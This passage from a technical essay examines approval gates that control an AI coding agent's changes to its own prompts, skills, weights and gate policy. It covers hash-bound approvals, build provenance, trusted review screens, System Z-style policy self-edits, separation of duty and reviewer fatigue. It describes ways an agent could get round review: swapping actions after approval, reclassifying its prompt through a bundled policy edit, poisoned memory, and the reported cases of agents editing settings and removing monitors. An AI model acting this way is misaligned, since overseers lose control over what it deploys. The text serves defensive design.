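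He and Yu's broker makes a similar comparison for infrastructure changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway for the actions of AI agents more generally. The gateway first puts the action into a standard form, because the same settings written in a different order would otherwise give a different hash. It then hashes the complete action, has the user's phone sign the hash, and executes only the stored action. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack cases from an existing benchmark, the gateway stopped every attempt to substitute a different action or reuse an approval. When approvals were not tied to the action, every such attempt succeeded. The paper also verifies the design with a theorem prover, under three stated assumptions.

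The trials show what binding achieves, but many systems lack it. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent and pass its actions on. They could measure binding in eight, and in four of these the action could still change after approval. By their reading, none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. Complete mediation has failed if the action that runs can differ from the one the user approved, even though the approval step ran.

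### Approval by name and approval by content

An approval without a hash usually refers to a name, such as a ticket number, a repository branch, a version label, a tool or a session. The content stored under that name may change after the approval. "Prompt, version 12" stays the same only if everybody follows the convention of not editing numbered versions, and "latest" has no such convention. An approval that includes a hash of the text applies only to that text, so any different text needs a new approval.

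European payment law adopted approval by content some years ago. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code authorising a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. If a customer approves a payment of €40 to a bookshop, the code can't be used to pay the bookshop €400 or to pay €40 to somebody else.

SLSA similarly advises developers to pin each third-party component "preferably by digest rather than version number", where a digest is a hash. Surapani and colleagues extend the idea to an agent's tools. They would tie each approved tool to its identity, version, source registry and schema hash, and the company would reconsider the tool if any of these changed. The schema describes what the tool does, and the model reads it to choose its actions, so they count it as part of the trusted computing base.

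But the schema only describes the tool, so its hash still matches if the program behind the tool changes and the description doesn't. Surapani and colleagues warn of this drift. If an outside company runs the tool, the engineer's employer has no file to hash. The same is true of a model that a company rents from a provider. The hash covers the model's name in the configuration, but only the provider knows exactly which weights that name refers to. The best the company can do then is approve the model by name, perhaps with a contract that requires the provider to announce changes and a set of test questions that the company repeats from time to time.

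### When new commits cancel an approval

Programmers have dealt with late edits for years, and their tools show how much discipline people will tolerate. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, colleagues review it, and somebody merges it into the main code. The developer can keep adding commits (saved edits) during the review.

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option to dismiss stale approvals. GitHub records the differences between the old and new code at the time of approval. If those differences later change, it dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until somebody approves again. A new commit or the merge of a related pull request into the same branch can trigger this. By default, the option is off and branch rules don't apply to administrators, so an organisation that requires review can still merge code that no reviewer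 saw.

GitHub also offers a weaker rule, which keeps earlier approvals but requires someone other than the person who made the latest edits to approve them. GitHub suggests this rule as a compromise for complicated pull requests with many reviewers, but says that dismissing stale reviews is safer if a team worries about people adding unapproved content to approved requests. Under the weaker rule, a security specialist's approval from Monday still counts on Friday, even if most of the code she read is gone by then.

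GitHub took until June 2023 to close three gaps between approved and merged content (GitHub, 2023). Merges that developers prepare on their own machines must now match the merge GitHub would have generated. With the stale-review option on, an approval now lapses if the merge base, the common starting point of the old and new code, changes after the review. An approval also now counts only for the pull request that received it. Each gap was a small failure of complete mediation, and their presence in a service with so many professional users suggests that a company writing its own gate should expect a few as well.

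OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* tells project owners to turn the option on. An older draft of SLSA recommended cancelling approvals after an edit but didn't require it, on the grounds that a requirement would reduce productivity too much. That concern is fair for human programmers, who may lose an afternoon waiting for a second review of a corrected comment, but it is weaker for an agent's self-modifications, which can usually wait. The main burden falls on the reviewing engineer, since an agent can produce twenty revisions in the time she takes to read one. To reduce that burden, the gate can show her what has changed since her last approval, as long as she signs the hash of the whole modification.

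### From source code to running program

Hashing works well for a prompt because the engineer reads the same text that the model receives. But many harnesses assemble the final prompt from templates, skills and tool descriptions, so the gate should hash and display the assembled version. Hashing works less well for the harness itself, because the engineer reads source code but the company runs a program that other software built from it.

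In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained why reading source code can't establish that the deployed program matches it. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run, and is itself produced by an earlier compiler. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. The first adds a secret way in whenever the compiler translates the Unix login program. The second adds both alterations whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself. Once this compiler is running, its author can remove the alterations from the source code, and each new compiler will still have them because the old one adds them. Somebody could then read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

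Thompson had first met the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics, an early time-sharing system, and Anderson had already asked for certified compilers or independent checks on their output. For a review gate, this means that approving source code amounts to approving the running program only if the company trusts whatever turned the source into that program. The compiler and the machines that run it therefore belong to the trusted computing base.

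Reproducible builds reduce this trust without removing it. Two machines that build the same source often produce slightly different files, because build tools record details such as the time of day. Developers can remove these differences so that anyone using the same source, tools and settings gets an identical file. The company can then build the harness on two separately managed machines and compare the hashes. The hashes will differ if someone has tampered with one machine, but they will match if both machines use the same altered compiler, even though both programs will be bad. David Wheeler proposed a test for this case in the 2000s, in which someone compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler and uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is unaltered and its builds are reproducible, the final file will be identical to it. The company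 then has to assume that two unrelated compilers don't share the same alteration, which is much easier to believe than that a single compiler is unaltered.

Most companies don't rebuild everything twice, but they can use a less demanding framework, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). It relies on provenance, a record of who built a file, by what process and from what inputs (SLSA, *Tracks*). The lowest build level requires only that the record exists. At the second level, the build service generates and signs it, and the third adds stronger isolation so that a build job can't tamper with its own record. The current version, 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a separate track for how people write, review and manage source code.

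A gate can use provenance to check that a program was built from the approved source. The engineer's signature covers a particular version of the source. The provenance record, signed by the build service, gives the version that was built and the hash of the resulting program. The gate allows deployment only if the version in the record is the one the engineer approved and the hash in the record matches the program being deployed. This works only if the build service really built the program from the source it recorded. SLSA lists the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders altered a company's software during each build, as an example of what its higher build levels are meant to make harder.

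A company that lets only the gate write to production should still compare hashes. SLSA warns that such permissions are "almost impossible to get right and keep right" and prefers an explicit signed statement about each file. SLSA's case studies include Google's deployment check.

SLSA does not cover whether the code is good. If an engineer approves a harmful change to the harness, the change will still have valid provenance. A file's SLSA level also does not cover the outside components it depends on, which each need their own record.

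### From the files to the screen

An engineer who signs the right hash may still have reviewed the wrong change, if her screen didn't show what the hash covers. The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book, addressed an early form of this problem, in which a program imitates the login screen to collect passwords. For its higher ratings, the Orange Book required a trusted path, a direct channel between a person at a terminal and the trusted computing base, which no other program could imitate. Ctrl+Alt+Delete in Windows is an example. It can bring up the genuine login screen because ordinary programs can't intercept the keys.

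Designers of digital signatures have a similar rule, "what you see is what you sign". Kodathala and colleagues note that it fails when whoever controls the display benefits from a mismatch between what is shown and what is signed. They add that an agent usually controls the chat or terminal in which it asks for approval. A separate signing device doesn't solve this by itself. The phone in their design signs the hash but can't display what the hash stands for, so the user still depends on the page in front of her.

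The gate should therefore build the review screen itself, from the frozen files. Any explanation from the agent can go in a box labeled as the agent's own account. Kodathala and colleagues add the stricter condition that two different actions must never produce the same screen. This is harder to meet for a prompt of several hundred lines than for a payment with a few fields, because review tools fold long files and text can contain characters that most screens don't show.

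Two recent experiments suggest that the source of the displayed text matters a great deal. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. With a screen built from the actual action, the models caught 98% of the attacks, compared with 30% when they saw the agent's description. They also refused 16% of harmless but similar requests, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. In one case, all 15 models approved an action when the agent's description left out part of what it would do, but refused it when they saw the action in full.

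*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a web browser that an AI agent operates. The system reads the recipient, the amount and other details from the form that the browser is about to submit. It shows them in the browser's interface, which a web page can't alter, and compares them with the form again just before sending. On a benchmark of 24 scenarios with five models, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time without this system and never with it. The agent completed 78% of the legitimate tasks.

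Neither experiment had human approvers. Kodathala and colleagues used language models and simulated people, and say their results are not evidence of how often people catch attacks. Irshad and colleagues simulated the user's decisions. Both experiments show that an approver can't object to something the screen leaves out, and that an accurate screen corrects this for short, structured actions. Whether an engineer would notice one bad line in a long, accurate display depends on her attention, which neither experiment tested. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, the second device added no measurable benefit to an accurate screen on the agent's own machine. A company with a limited budget should probably make the screen accurate before buying second devices, though a screen on a machine the agent controls is only as trustworthy as that machine.

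### Weights that nobody can read

For fine-tuned weights, "what you see is what you sign" has no straightforward meaning. The gate can freeze the weights file, hash it and deploy exactly that file, but the file contains billions of numbers that the engineer can't usefully read. Listing the differences from the old weights doesn't help either, since fine-tuning may change a great many numbers by small amounts, and nobody can tell from them that the agent has become less careful about running tests. The hash changes completely whether the new weights behave almost identically or very differently, so it doesn't show how important the change is.

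Reproducible builds don't do much to solve this problem. Two training runs on the same data often produce slightly different weights, because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. Repeating the training on a second machine and comparing hashes therefore usually can't confirm that a weight file came from the data in its record.

The engineer has to approve the weights on indirect evidence, such as the training data, the record of how the company produced the file, and its test results. The hash can still help by tying this evidence to the file. The test report should contain the hash of the weights that the testers ran, and the gate should block any weights with a different hash. Companies often compress a model's weights after testing to make it cheaper to run, which creates a different file with somewhat different behaviour. Deploying that file untested is a common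 and innocent mistake, and the gate would prevent it by blocking the compressed version until the company tested it. The company still wouldn't know what the weights would do in a situation that nobody tested.

### Text that arrives after approval

Prompts and skills pose the opposite problem, because the engineer can read every word but the material they refer to may change after approval. Suppose the agent proposes a skill that reads "Before submitting a fix, follow the steps in the billing team's testing guide." The engineer reads the guide, finds it sensible and approves the skill. Later, the billing team or someone else edits the guide. The skill's hash still matches, so the gate detects no change, and the agent follows instructions the engineer has never seen. This is the same gap between check and use, but it recurs every time the agent reads the guide.

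Memory causes the same problem from inside the system. Surapani and colleagues describe how text from an untrusted source can enter an agent's memory in one session and return in a later one as if it were established fact. The agent then relies on the text even though no person decided to trust it. The paper cites research in which agents were more vulnerable to false memories than to direct attempts to mislead them.

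The company can include some of this text in what the hash covers. It can copy the testing guide into the skill, so that the engineer approves the actual steps, or have the harness fetch the guide and refuse to use it if its hash has changed. Either way, somebody must review each new edition, and the agent may follow outdated steps until then. That is reasonable for a guide that changes twice a year, but it can't work for bug reports, because the agent's job is to read new ones. For such text, Surapani and colleagues recommend labelling everything the agent reads with its source and requiring a separate authorisation check before text from an untrusted source can lead to a sensitive action. If a bug report leads the agent to change its own prompt, the engineer must review the new prompt like any other.

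## Can the gate be kept out of reach of the system it governs?

Comparing hashes before deployment doesn't help if the agent can edit the program that compares them, or add its own account to the list of people whose signatures count. Anderson's tamperproof requirement rules out both. A company can meet it fairly easily for the current gate by giving the agent no write access to any part of it. But the gate also needs updates, which the company may want the agent to write, and restricting write access doesn't protect the gate if the agent can impersonate an engineer who approves those updates.

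### What the agent must not be able to change

The enforcement part may be a short program, but its decisions depend on several other things that the agent could alter instead.

| What needs protection | What would keep the agent away from it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's code | A separate machine, or at least an account the agent can't use | A second system to run and patch |
| The policy on which changes need whose approval | Storage that only the gate's maintainers can write to | Slow corrections when a rule turns out to be wrong |
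| The approval record | Storage under another account that accepts new entries but no edits | Mistakes stay in the record beside their corrections |
| Signing keys | A hardware token that each engineer carries | Lost tokens, and no approvals from an engineer who left hers at home |
| The list of reviewers | A file outside the agent's repository, or the staff directory | Delays when somebody joins or leaves |
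| Tests of the agent's own changes | A repository the agent can't write to | An engineer has to mend every broken test |
| Logs | A collector on another machine that receives entries as events happen | Storage, and another service to maintain |

A separate account costs less than a separate machine but protects less, because it relies on the operating system to keep the two accounts apart. It does not protect against an agent with administrator rights on the machine. The difference matters in practice because agents have already edited their own settings and removed monitors.

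Of the items in the table, only the signing keys have to be secret. The agent can safely read the gate's code and policy, and reading the policy may help it submit proposals in the right form. Under open design, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, protection shouldn't depend on an attacker's ignorance of how the mechanism works. Tests are a partial exception. An agent that has read them can tailor a change to pass them, so the company may want to hide some.

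Tests also cause the most friction, because much of a bug-fixing agent's work is writing them. The agent should still be able to edit the internal service's tests, but not the ones that score changes to its own prompt and skills. People other than the agent can tamper with those tests too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent improves another and can also revise its own method of improvement. When the experimenters contaminated the benchmark, the improving agent gave the other agent a lasting instruction that made its code less secure. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A company therefore has to protect its tests from everyone who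 might tamper with them, and fixing the tests afterwards doesn't remove the harmful changes already made to the agent.

Logs can be incomplete even when they are out of the agent's reach. *Composite identity*, in the manual for the code-hosting service GitLab, warns that an agent's membership of a project shows only that it could have read the project's data, not that it did. GitLab's audit events for an agent's requests also leave out Git operations such as copying a whole repository. An engineer who relies on the log to learn what the agent did before proposing a change needs to know about such gaps.

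People tend to relax separation when it slows them down. When GitHub's Copilot cloud agent pushes a code change, the repository's automated workflows, including its tests, by default wait for a person's approval to run, because they may have access to passwords and tokens. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), this wait delays feedback on the agent's work, and administrators can turn it off. That may be a reasonable trade for some repositories, but the setting is part of the gate's policy, so the agent shouldn't be able to change it.

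### System Z

Few companies would keep a gate that nobody could alter, even though it would be easy to protect, because they would need to fix bugs or relax rules that proved too strict. If the AI system that the gate governs writes those updates, changes to the gate's code and policy become self-modifications. Pu and colleagues point out that a system able to revise how it improves may also revise validation, access control, auditing or rollback, and that earlier verification may then no longer hold.

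In the 1980s John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed how badly this can go while every formal check passes. He was criticising a model of security for classified information by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, which was then the standard basis for verifying such systems. In the model, a system's state includes *b*, the set of accesses in progress; *M*, an access matrix; and *f*, a function that gives each user a clearance and each file a classification. The state is secure if every access in *b* meets three conditions:

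- The user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification for any reading or writing.
- The user's current level, which may be lower than her clearance, is at least the file's level for reading, equal to it for writing, and no higher than it for adding text without reading. This is to stop her from copying secrets into a less secret file.
- The matrix *M* permits the access.

Under Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem, a system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state and no action adds or leaves in place any access that violates the security conditions in the new state. The proof is by induction, since a system that starts secure and moves only from one secure state to another never reaches an insecure one.

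McLean's *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987) describes System Z, which satisfies the theorem. It starts in a secure state and has only one kind of action. When a user asks for any access to any file, the system lowers every user and every file to the lowest level, enters the permission in *M*, and grants the access. Suppose a clerk with no clearance asks to read a top-secret war plan. The system puts the clerk and the plan at the same level and lists him in *M* as a permitted reader. All three conditions hold, so the new state is secure by definition, even though the clerk is reading the plan.

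The theorem does not exclude System Z because it tests each access against labels that the same action may have just rewritten. McLean had already made the general complaint, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, that the theorem could be proved for obviously insecure models.

A review gate can have the same defect. Suppose its policy lets minor changes deploy at once but requires an engineer's signature for major ones. The policy is a file, and the agent may propose edits to it. The agent submits a single proposal containing a new prompt and an edited policy that classes prompts as minor. If the gate applies the edited policy to that proposal, the prompt goes live without a signature, and an auditor who later checks the log will find that every deployed change complied with the policy.

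Code-hosting services have similar features. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, takes its instructions and skills from the branch under review, not from the branch that the changes will join. GitHub says this lets developers test new instructions before merging them. The arrangement does little harm while the reviewer only comments. But since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the number a repository requires. A proposed change could then include instructions for a reviewer whose approval counts towards merging it. GitHub leaves the option off by default and lets administrators choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so they can exclude the instruction files.

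GitLab's approval rules raise the same problem. In early 2025, a merge request's author could edit the approval rule on that request (GitLab's term for a pull request) unless an administrator had prevented it. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* still lists preventing such edits as an option.

### Tranquility and a rule for changing the gate

Some defenders of Bell and LaPadula replied that tranquility, a restriction on changing labels, was an unstated assumption of the model. Strong tranquility forbids any label change while the system is running. Weak tranquility forbids only changes that break the policy, such as lowering a user's clearance while she has a secret file open. The first version of the theorem had required levels to stay the same. McLean answered that the later version, the one people relied on, didn't mention tranquility, and that one of its example rules violated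 tranquility. He thought that a complete ban on changing labels would make any model "too confining to be practical".

McLean's own repair defined a secure action as well as a secure state. An action may grant an access or change a level, but not both, and it may change a level only if every access in progress would still be legitimate afterwards. This excludes System Z, but not a slower version that lowers a file's label while nobody is reading it and grants access in the next step. McLean saw this and called his own treatment of level changes "all too cavalier". No rule about individual steps had been enough without somebody to control the labels, and he suggested adding a security officer and distinct roles for operations such as downgrading.

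For a review gate, the argument leads to four rules:

1. *Old policy*: the gate applies the policy already in force, never one that arrives inside the proposal.
2. *Separate proposals*: a proposal that changes the gate changes nothing else.
3. *Lapsed approvals*: when the policy changes, approvals still waiting for deployment lapse, and the gate checks the live configuration against the new policy.
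4. *Stricter approval*: a change to the gate needs two approvals from a named group, and the agent can't submit one alone. It may write a draft, but an engineer has to submit it as her own, which makes her its author and bars her from approving it.

The old-policy rule is enough to stop the agent from reclassifying a prompt and deploying it in a single step. A policy edit is harder to overlook in a separate proposal than among forty lines of prompt. Letting approvals lapse is a form of weak tranquility, applied to waiting proposals instead of open files. But only the stricter approval for policy edits stops the agent from getting one approved today as a routine change and deploying its prompt under the new policy tomorrow.

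Ordinary tools can enforce much of the stricter approval. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from a named team for changes to chosen files, such as two from the security team for anything that affects authentication. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) gives an example that requires two approvals for workflow files. A company could apply the rule to the gate's code, policy and tests. If the list of reviewers is in the repository, it needs the same protection. GitHub's *About code owners* describes such a list, kept in a file that names the owners of each part of the code, and administrators decide whether an owner's approval is compulsory.

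The stricter approval requires an author and two approvers who all understand the gate, so a company with two engineers is one person short. It could pay an outsider to act as one of the approvers, or use a gate so simple that it rarely needs changing.

The case for these rules rests mostly on System Z, and very little of it comes from experiments. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise and reuse their own improvement methods have looked mainly at capability gains. Fewer have tested whether constraints survive the revisions or whether people can still intervene effectively.

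### Where the regress stops

The stricter gate also has code and a policy that somebody will eventually want to change. A third gate could control those changes, but it would have the same problem.

One option is to make the topmost gate's code unchangeable while the system runs, as some self-improving systems do when they separate a fixed kernel from the parts that can change. This is strong tranquility. It suits a program that only compares hashes and checks signatures, because such a program may need no new features for years. But any bug in it will remain until somebody stops the system and installs a corrected version. Whoever can do that ultimately controls the gate, so fixed code makes changes rarer but doesn't determine who may make them.

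Hardware can make a change require physical access. An agent can't flip a switch on a circuit board, and a hardware security module signs messages without releasing its key to any program. These protections are stronger than anything an operating system offers. But the module will sign whatever its configuration allows, and its manufacturer may issue updates to its internal software. The company therefore has to trust its hardware, as Anderson did.

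The remaining answer is to have a named group of people control the topmost gate. Five people might each hold a key, and any change to the gate would need three signatures. They can fix a bug the same afternoon, which a chip can't, but they can also be tired or misled, and they may sign what a trusted colleague has already signed. The internet's domain name system combines people with hardware. Its most important signing key is kept in security modules at two American sites, and at least three of the seven keyholders assigned to a site normally have to attend before anyone can use it.

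People therefore have final control under every arrangement, and fixed code and hardware determine how hard it is for them to make changes. Anderson's design also relied on people, since an outside authority filled in the access matrix. It is sensible to give final control to a small group that also controls changes to its own rules, much as a constitution's amendment procedure applies to itself. Such a group could repeat the slow version of System Z by voting, within its rules, to reduce the required signatures from three to two and later to one. The company has to make sure that no series of permitted steps gives the agent a vote. This is an instance of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's question about leaking rights, and it is easy to answer if only members can add members and the agent holds none of their keys.

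Rules about changes also need a secure starting point. McLean concluded that security can't be defined by secure actions alone, any more than by secure states alone, because a system that starts insecure can remain so even if every step is safe. A gate's starting point is its first version, which no gate approved. A coding agent may well have written that version, in which case at least two people should read it as carefully as they would any later change before the company connects the agent to it.

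### Separation of duty

To deny the agent a vote, the gate must identify each voter. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about secrecy. In their model, users can alter important data only through certified programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data.

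The model also requires separation of duty, which divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. When a company buys supplies, for example, one employee places the order, another confirms that the goods arrived, and a third pays. An employee who wants the company to pay a fictitious supplier then needs accomplices. To protect the list, Clark and Wilson allowed only the person who certifies a program to change who can run it, and barred that person from running it. Similarly, whoever maintains a review gate's list of reviewers shouldn't be on it. The group that ends the regress can't comply because it controls its own membership, and that is a good reason to keep it away from everyday approvals.

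Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. Under static separation, some employees only write changes and others only approve them. Engineers often do both, so they need dynamic separation, which only stops an engineer from approving changes she wrote herself. Nash and Poland gave a commercial example of a dynamic rule that the mechanisms in the Orange Book couldn't implement by themselves, although software could do so efficiently. A gate with a dynamic rule has to record who wrote each proposal, and the rule works only if that record is correct.

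When an agent works under an engineer's login, the gate may attribute the agent's actions to the engineer. If the agent proposes a new prompt, the gate records the engineer as the author and asks a colleague to approve it. That is harmless so far, but if the colleague's agent also runs under the colleague's login, that agent may approve the prompt. The record then shows two different people, as the rule requires, although no person has read the prompt. The gate identifies only the logins, which don't show whether a person or a program used them.

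Giving the agent its own account fixes this but allows a different mistake. The engineer asks the agent for a change, the agent submits it under its own name, and the engineer approves it. One person has then both requested and approved the change, even though the names on it differ. A gate should therefore treat the agent, whoever instructed it, and every account whose credentials it can use as a single party. Approval should also require something the agent can't operate, such as a token the engineer has to touch.

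### Who may approve an agent's pull request

The two code-hosting services have adopted much of this for agents they run themselves. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, an engineer who asks Copilot's agent for a change can't supply the required approval, so another reviewer has to. By mid-2026, GitHub also barred the agent from approving or merging pull requests and let it push to only one branch at a time. GitHub lists the agent as the author of its commits and the person who gave it the task as co-author. According to GitHub's *About third-party coding agents*, the same limits apply to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex when they work through GitHub.

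GitLab reaches a similar result with a single credential that identifies both the agent's service account (an account for a program) and the person who started the task. A request succeeds only if both have permission, so neither gains access through the other. GitLab records the person as the author of the merge request because it considers prompting an AI system to write code equivalent to writing it. *Composite Identity*, a guide for GitLab's own developers, explains that if the service account were the author, the person could approve the request herself. A second safeguard, which bars anyone who committed code to a merge request from approving it, is optional.

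GitHub and GitLab differ in how they handle changes that nobody requested, which are likely to be common in self-modification. GitHub attributes work from scheduled or automatic runs to the person who created the automation, and doesn't let that person approve it. On GitLab, the service account is both author and committer for such work, so neither safeguard stops the person who set up the automation from approving it. GitHub's rule suits a review gate better, because that person is usually the one most inclined to trust the automation's output. GitLab also warns that if several features share one service account, that account may appear to have both written and reviewed a merge request.

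Neither service can reliably identify an agent that it doesn't run. GitLab's combined identity doesn't cover its own chat agent in the browser and the code editor. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) describes signatures that confirm which commits came from the Copilot cloud agent. But a commit without one may still come from a different agent running on an engineer's laptop and using her login and keys.

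GitHub now also lets Copilot be the second party. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Days later, it added an option to count Copilot's approvals, and the announcement made no exception for that agent's work. In a repository that requires one approval, an engineer might now get Copilot's reviewer to approve a change by Copilot's agent without a colleague seeing it. Copilot's approval, like a person's, lapses if somebody adds new commits, so it at least applies to a definite version. But the same vendor supplies the author and the approver, and they may well miss the same mistakes, which weakens the separation of privilege that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A company that wants a person to approve every self-modification should keep the agent's prompts, skills and settings off the list of paths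 that Copilot may approve.

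## Can a human reviewer meet requirements written for a mechanism?

Keeping Copilot away from the agent's prompts, skills and settings means an engineer has to approve every change to them, but she might not notice a bad one. No engineer could meet Anderson's three requirements. She doesn't have to if they apply only to the part of the gate that enforces approval, but that part guarantees only that somebody signed. The value of her signature depends on how many harmful changes she refuses, and recent evidence suggests that people who approve a long stream of requests from an AI system may refuse very few.

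### The case against a human checkpoint

Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough for people to analyse and test completely. An engineer has no source code to read, and no finite set of tests could cover every prompt, skill and weights file she might have to judge. A program that compares two hashes gives the same answer every time, but testing an engineer once wouldn't show what she would do later, when she might be tired, in a hurry or more inclined to trust the agent.

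A human reviewer isn't tamperproof either. The agent can't alter her directly, but it writes the change she reviews and often the explanation, so it supplies most of the evidence for her decision. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes a review process run largely by AI agents, lists this among the weaknesses of its own design. When an agent writes a detailed and authoritative description of a change, developers tend to accept the description without checking it. In the paper's example, an agent links a change to the wrong issue and a developer approves the link. Other agents then summarise the change based on that issue and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise.

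Even "always invoked" is doubtful for a person, because the gate can require a signature for every change but can't make the engineer read what she signs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) review older research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence, and complacency, the reduced monitoring that follows when a system has been reliable for a while. One of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed said of an agent, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

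On this view, a gate with a person in it fails all three requirements, however carefully the company has built the rest.

### How far the reply goes

The reply is that the engineer only supplies an input to the enforcement mechanism, like the people who filled in Anderson's access matrix, and Anderson didn't demand proof that those people had cleared the right users.

 

With such a gate, a company can show that the agent never deploys anything alone, find out who approved each version, and restore the last good one. An engineer can also refuse a change for a reason nobody thought to write into the policy.

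But if she approves every change, the company gets the same deployments as if the agent could deploy whatever it liked, only a little later. The guarantee about authorisation still holds, but it no longer protects against harm.

Real approval rates are close to that limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts that appear before the agent acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off altogether.

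A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Let *h* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *c* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of harmful proposals she refuses) and *f* the share of harmless ones she refuses by mistake. Her approval rate is then

*A* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *c*).

Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 2.2% of the rest approves 97% of all proposals. A reviewer who refuses 3% of proposals at random also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the harmful ones. A company that looks only at its approval log can't tell these two reviewers apart.

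Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many users who reject a plan probably just want something different, so these rates don't measure how well people spot danger. The difference does suggest that people exercise more judgment over a plan they care about than over one command in a long series.

The approval rate was much lower for changes to *AskALCF*, the support agent whose changes need expert approval. Its developers tested 12 changes to the rules and prompts that diagnose the agent's failures, accepted three and rejected nine. For each change, they named in advance which cases it should improve and which it should leave alone, then compared the results with labels from domain scientists. They also tested a rewording that should have had no effect. It altered 9 of 171 results in one run and 11 in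 another, so they could estimate how much apparent improvement was due to chance. If a reviewer doesn't answer an item, the system records it as uncertain, never as agreement. These reviewers had good evidence for rejecting changes, but they judged only 12 over a whole campaign, not 200 a week.

### Review when agents write most of the code

The best evidence on heavier review loads comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice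 as many to handle.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer's monthly count of reviews with comments stayed at about three, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, since a good change may need none. But if reviewers had read the additional changes just as carefully, they would probably have commented more often.

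The company's quality measures didn't get worse. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The researchers conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would be even weaker for a gate on self-modification, because a prompt that makes an agent slightly careless may never give anyone a reason to reverse it.

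This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and an ambitious target, so others may not see such large effects. Anthropic appears to be at least as dependent on AI. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Since Anthropic uses Claude to help develop later versions of Claude, some of this review is already close to what a gate on self-modification would need.

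The evidence from public repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may explain it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest.

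Some companies have chosen to forgo human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Developers elsewhere told the researchers that the volume of pull requests tires reviewers and leads to shallow or skipped reviews.

### How many defects reviewers catch

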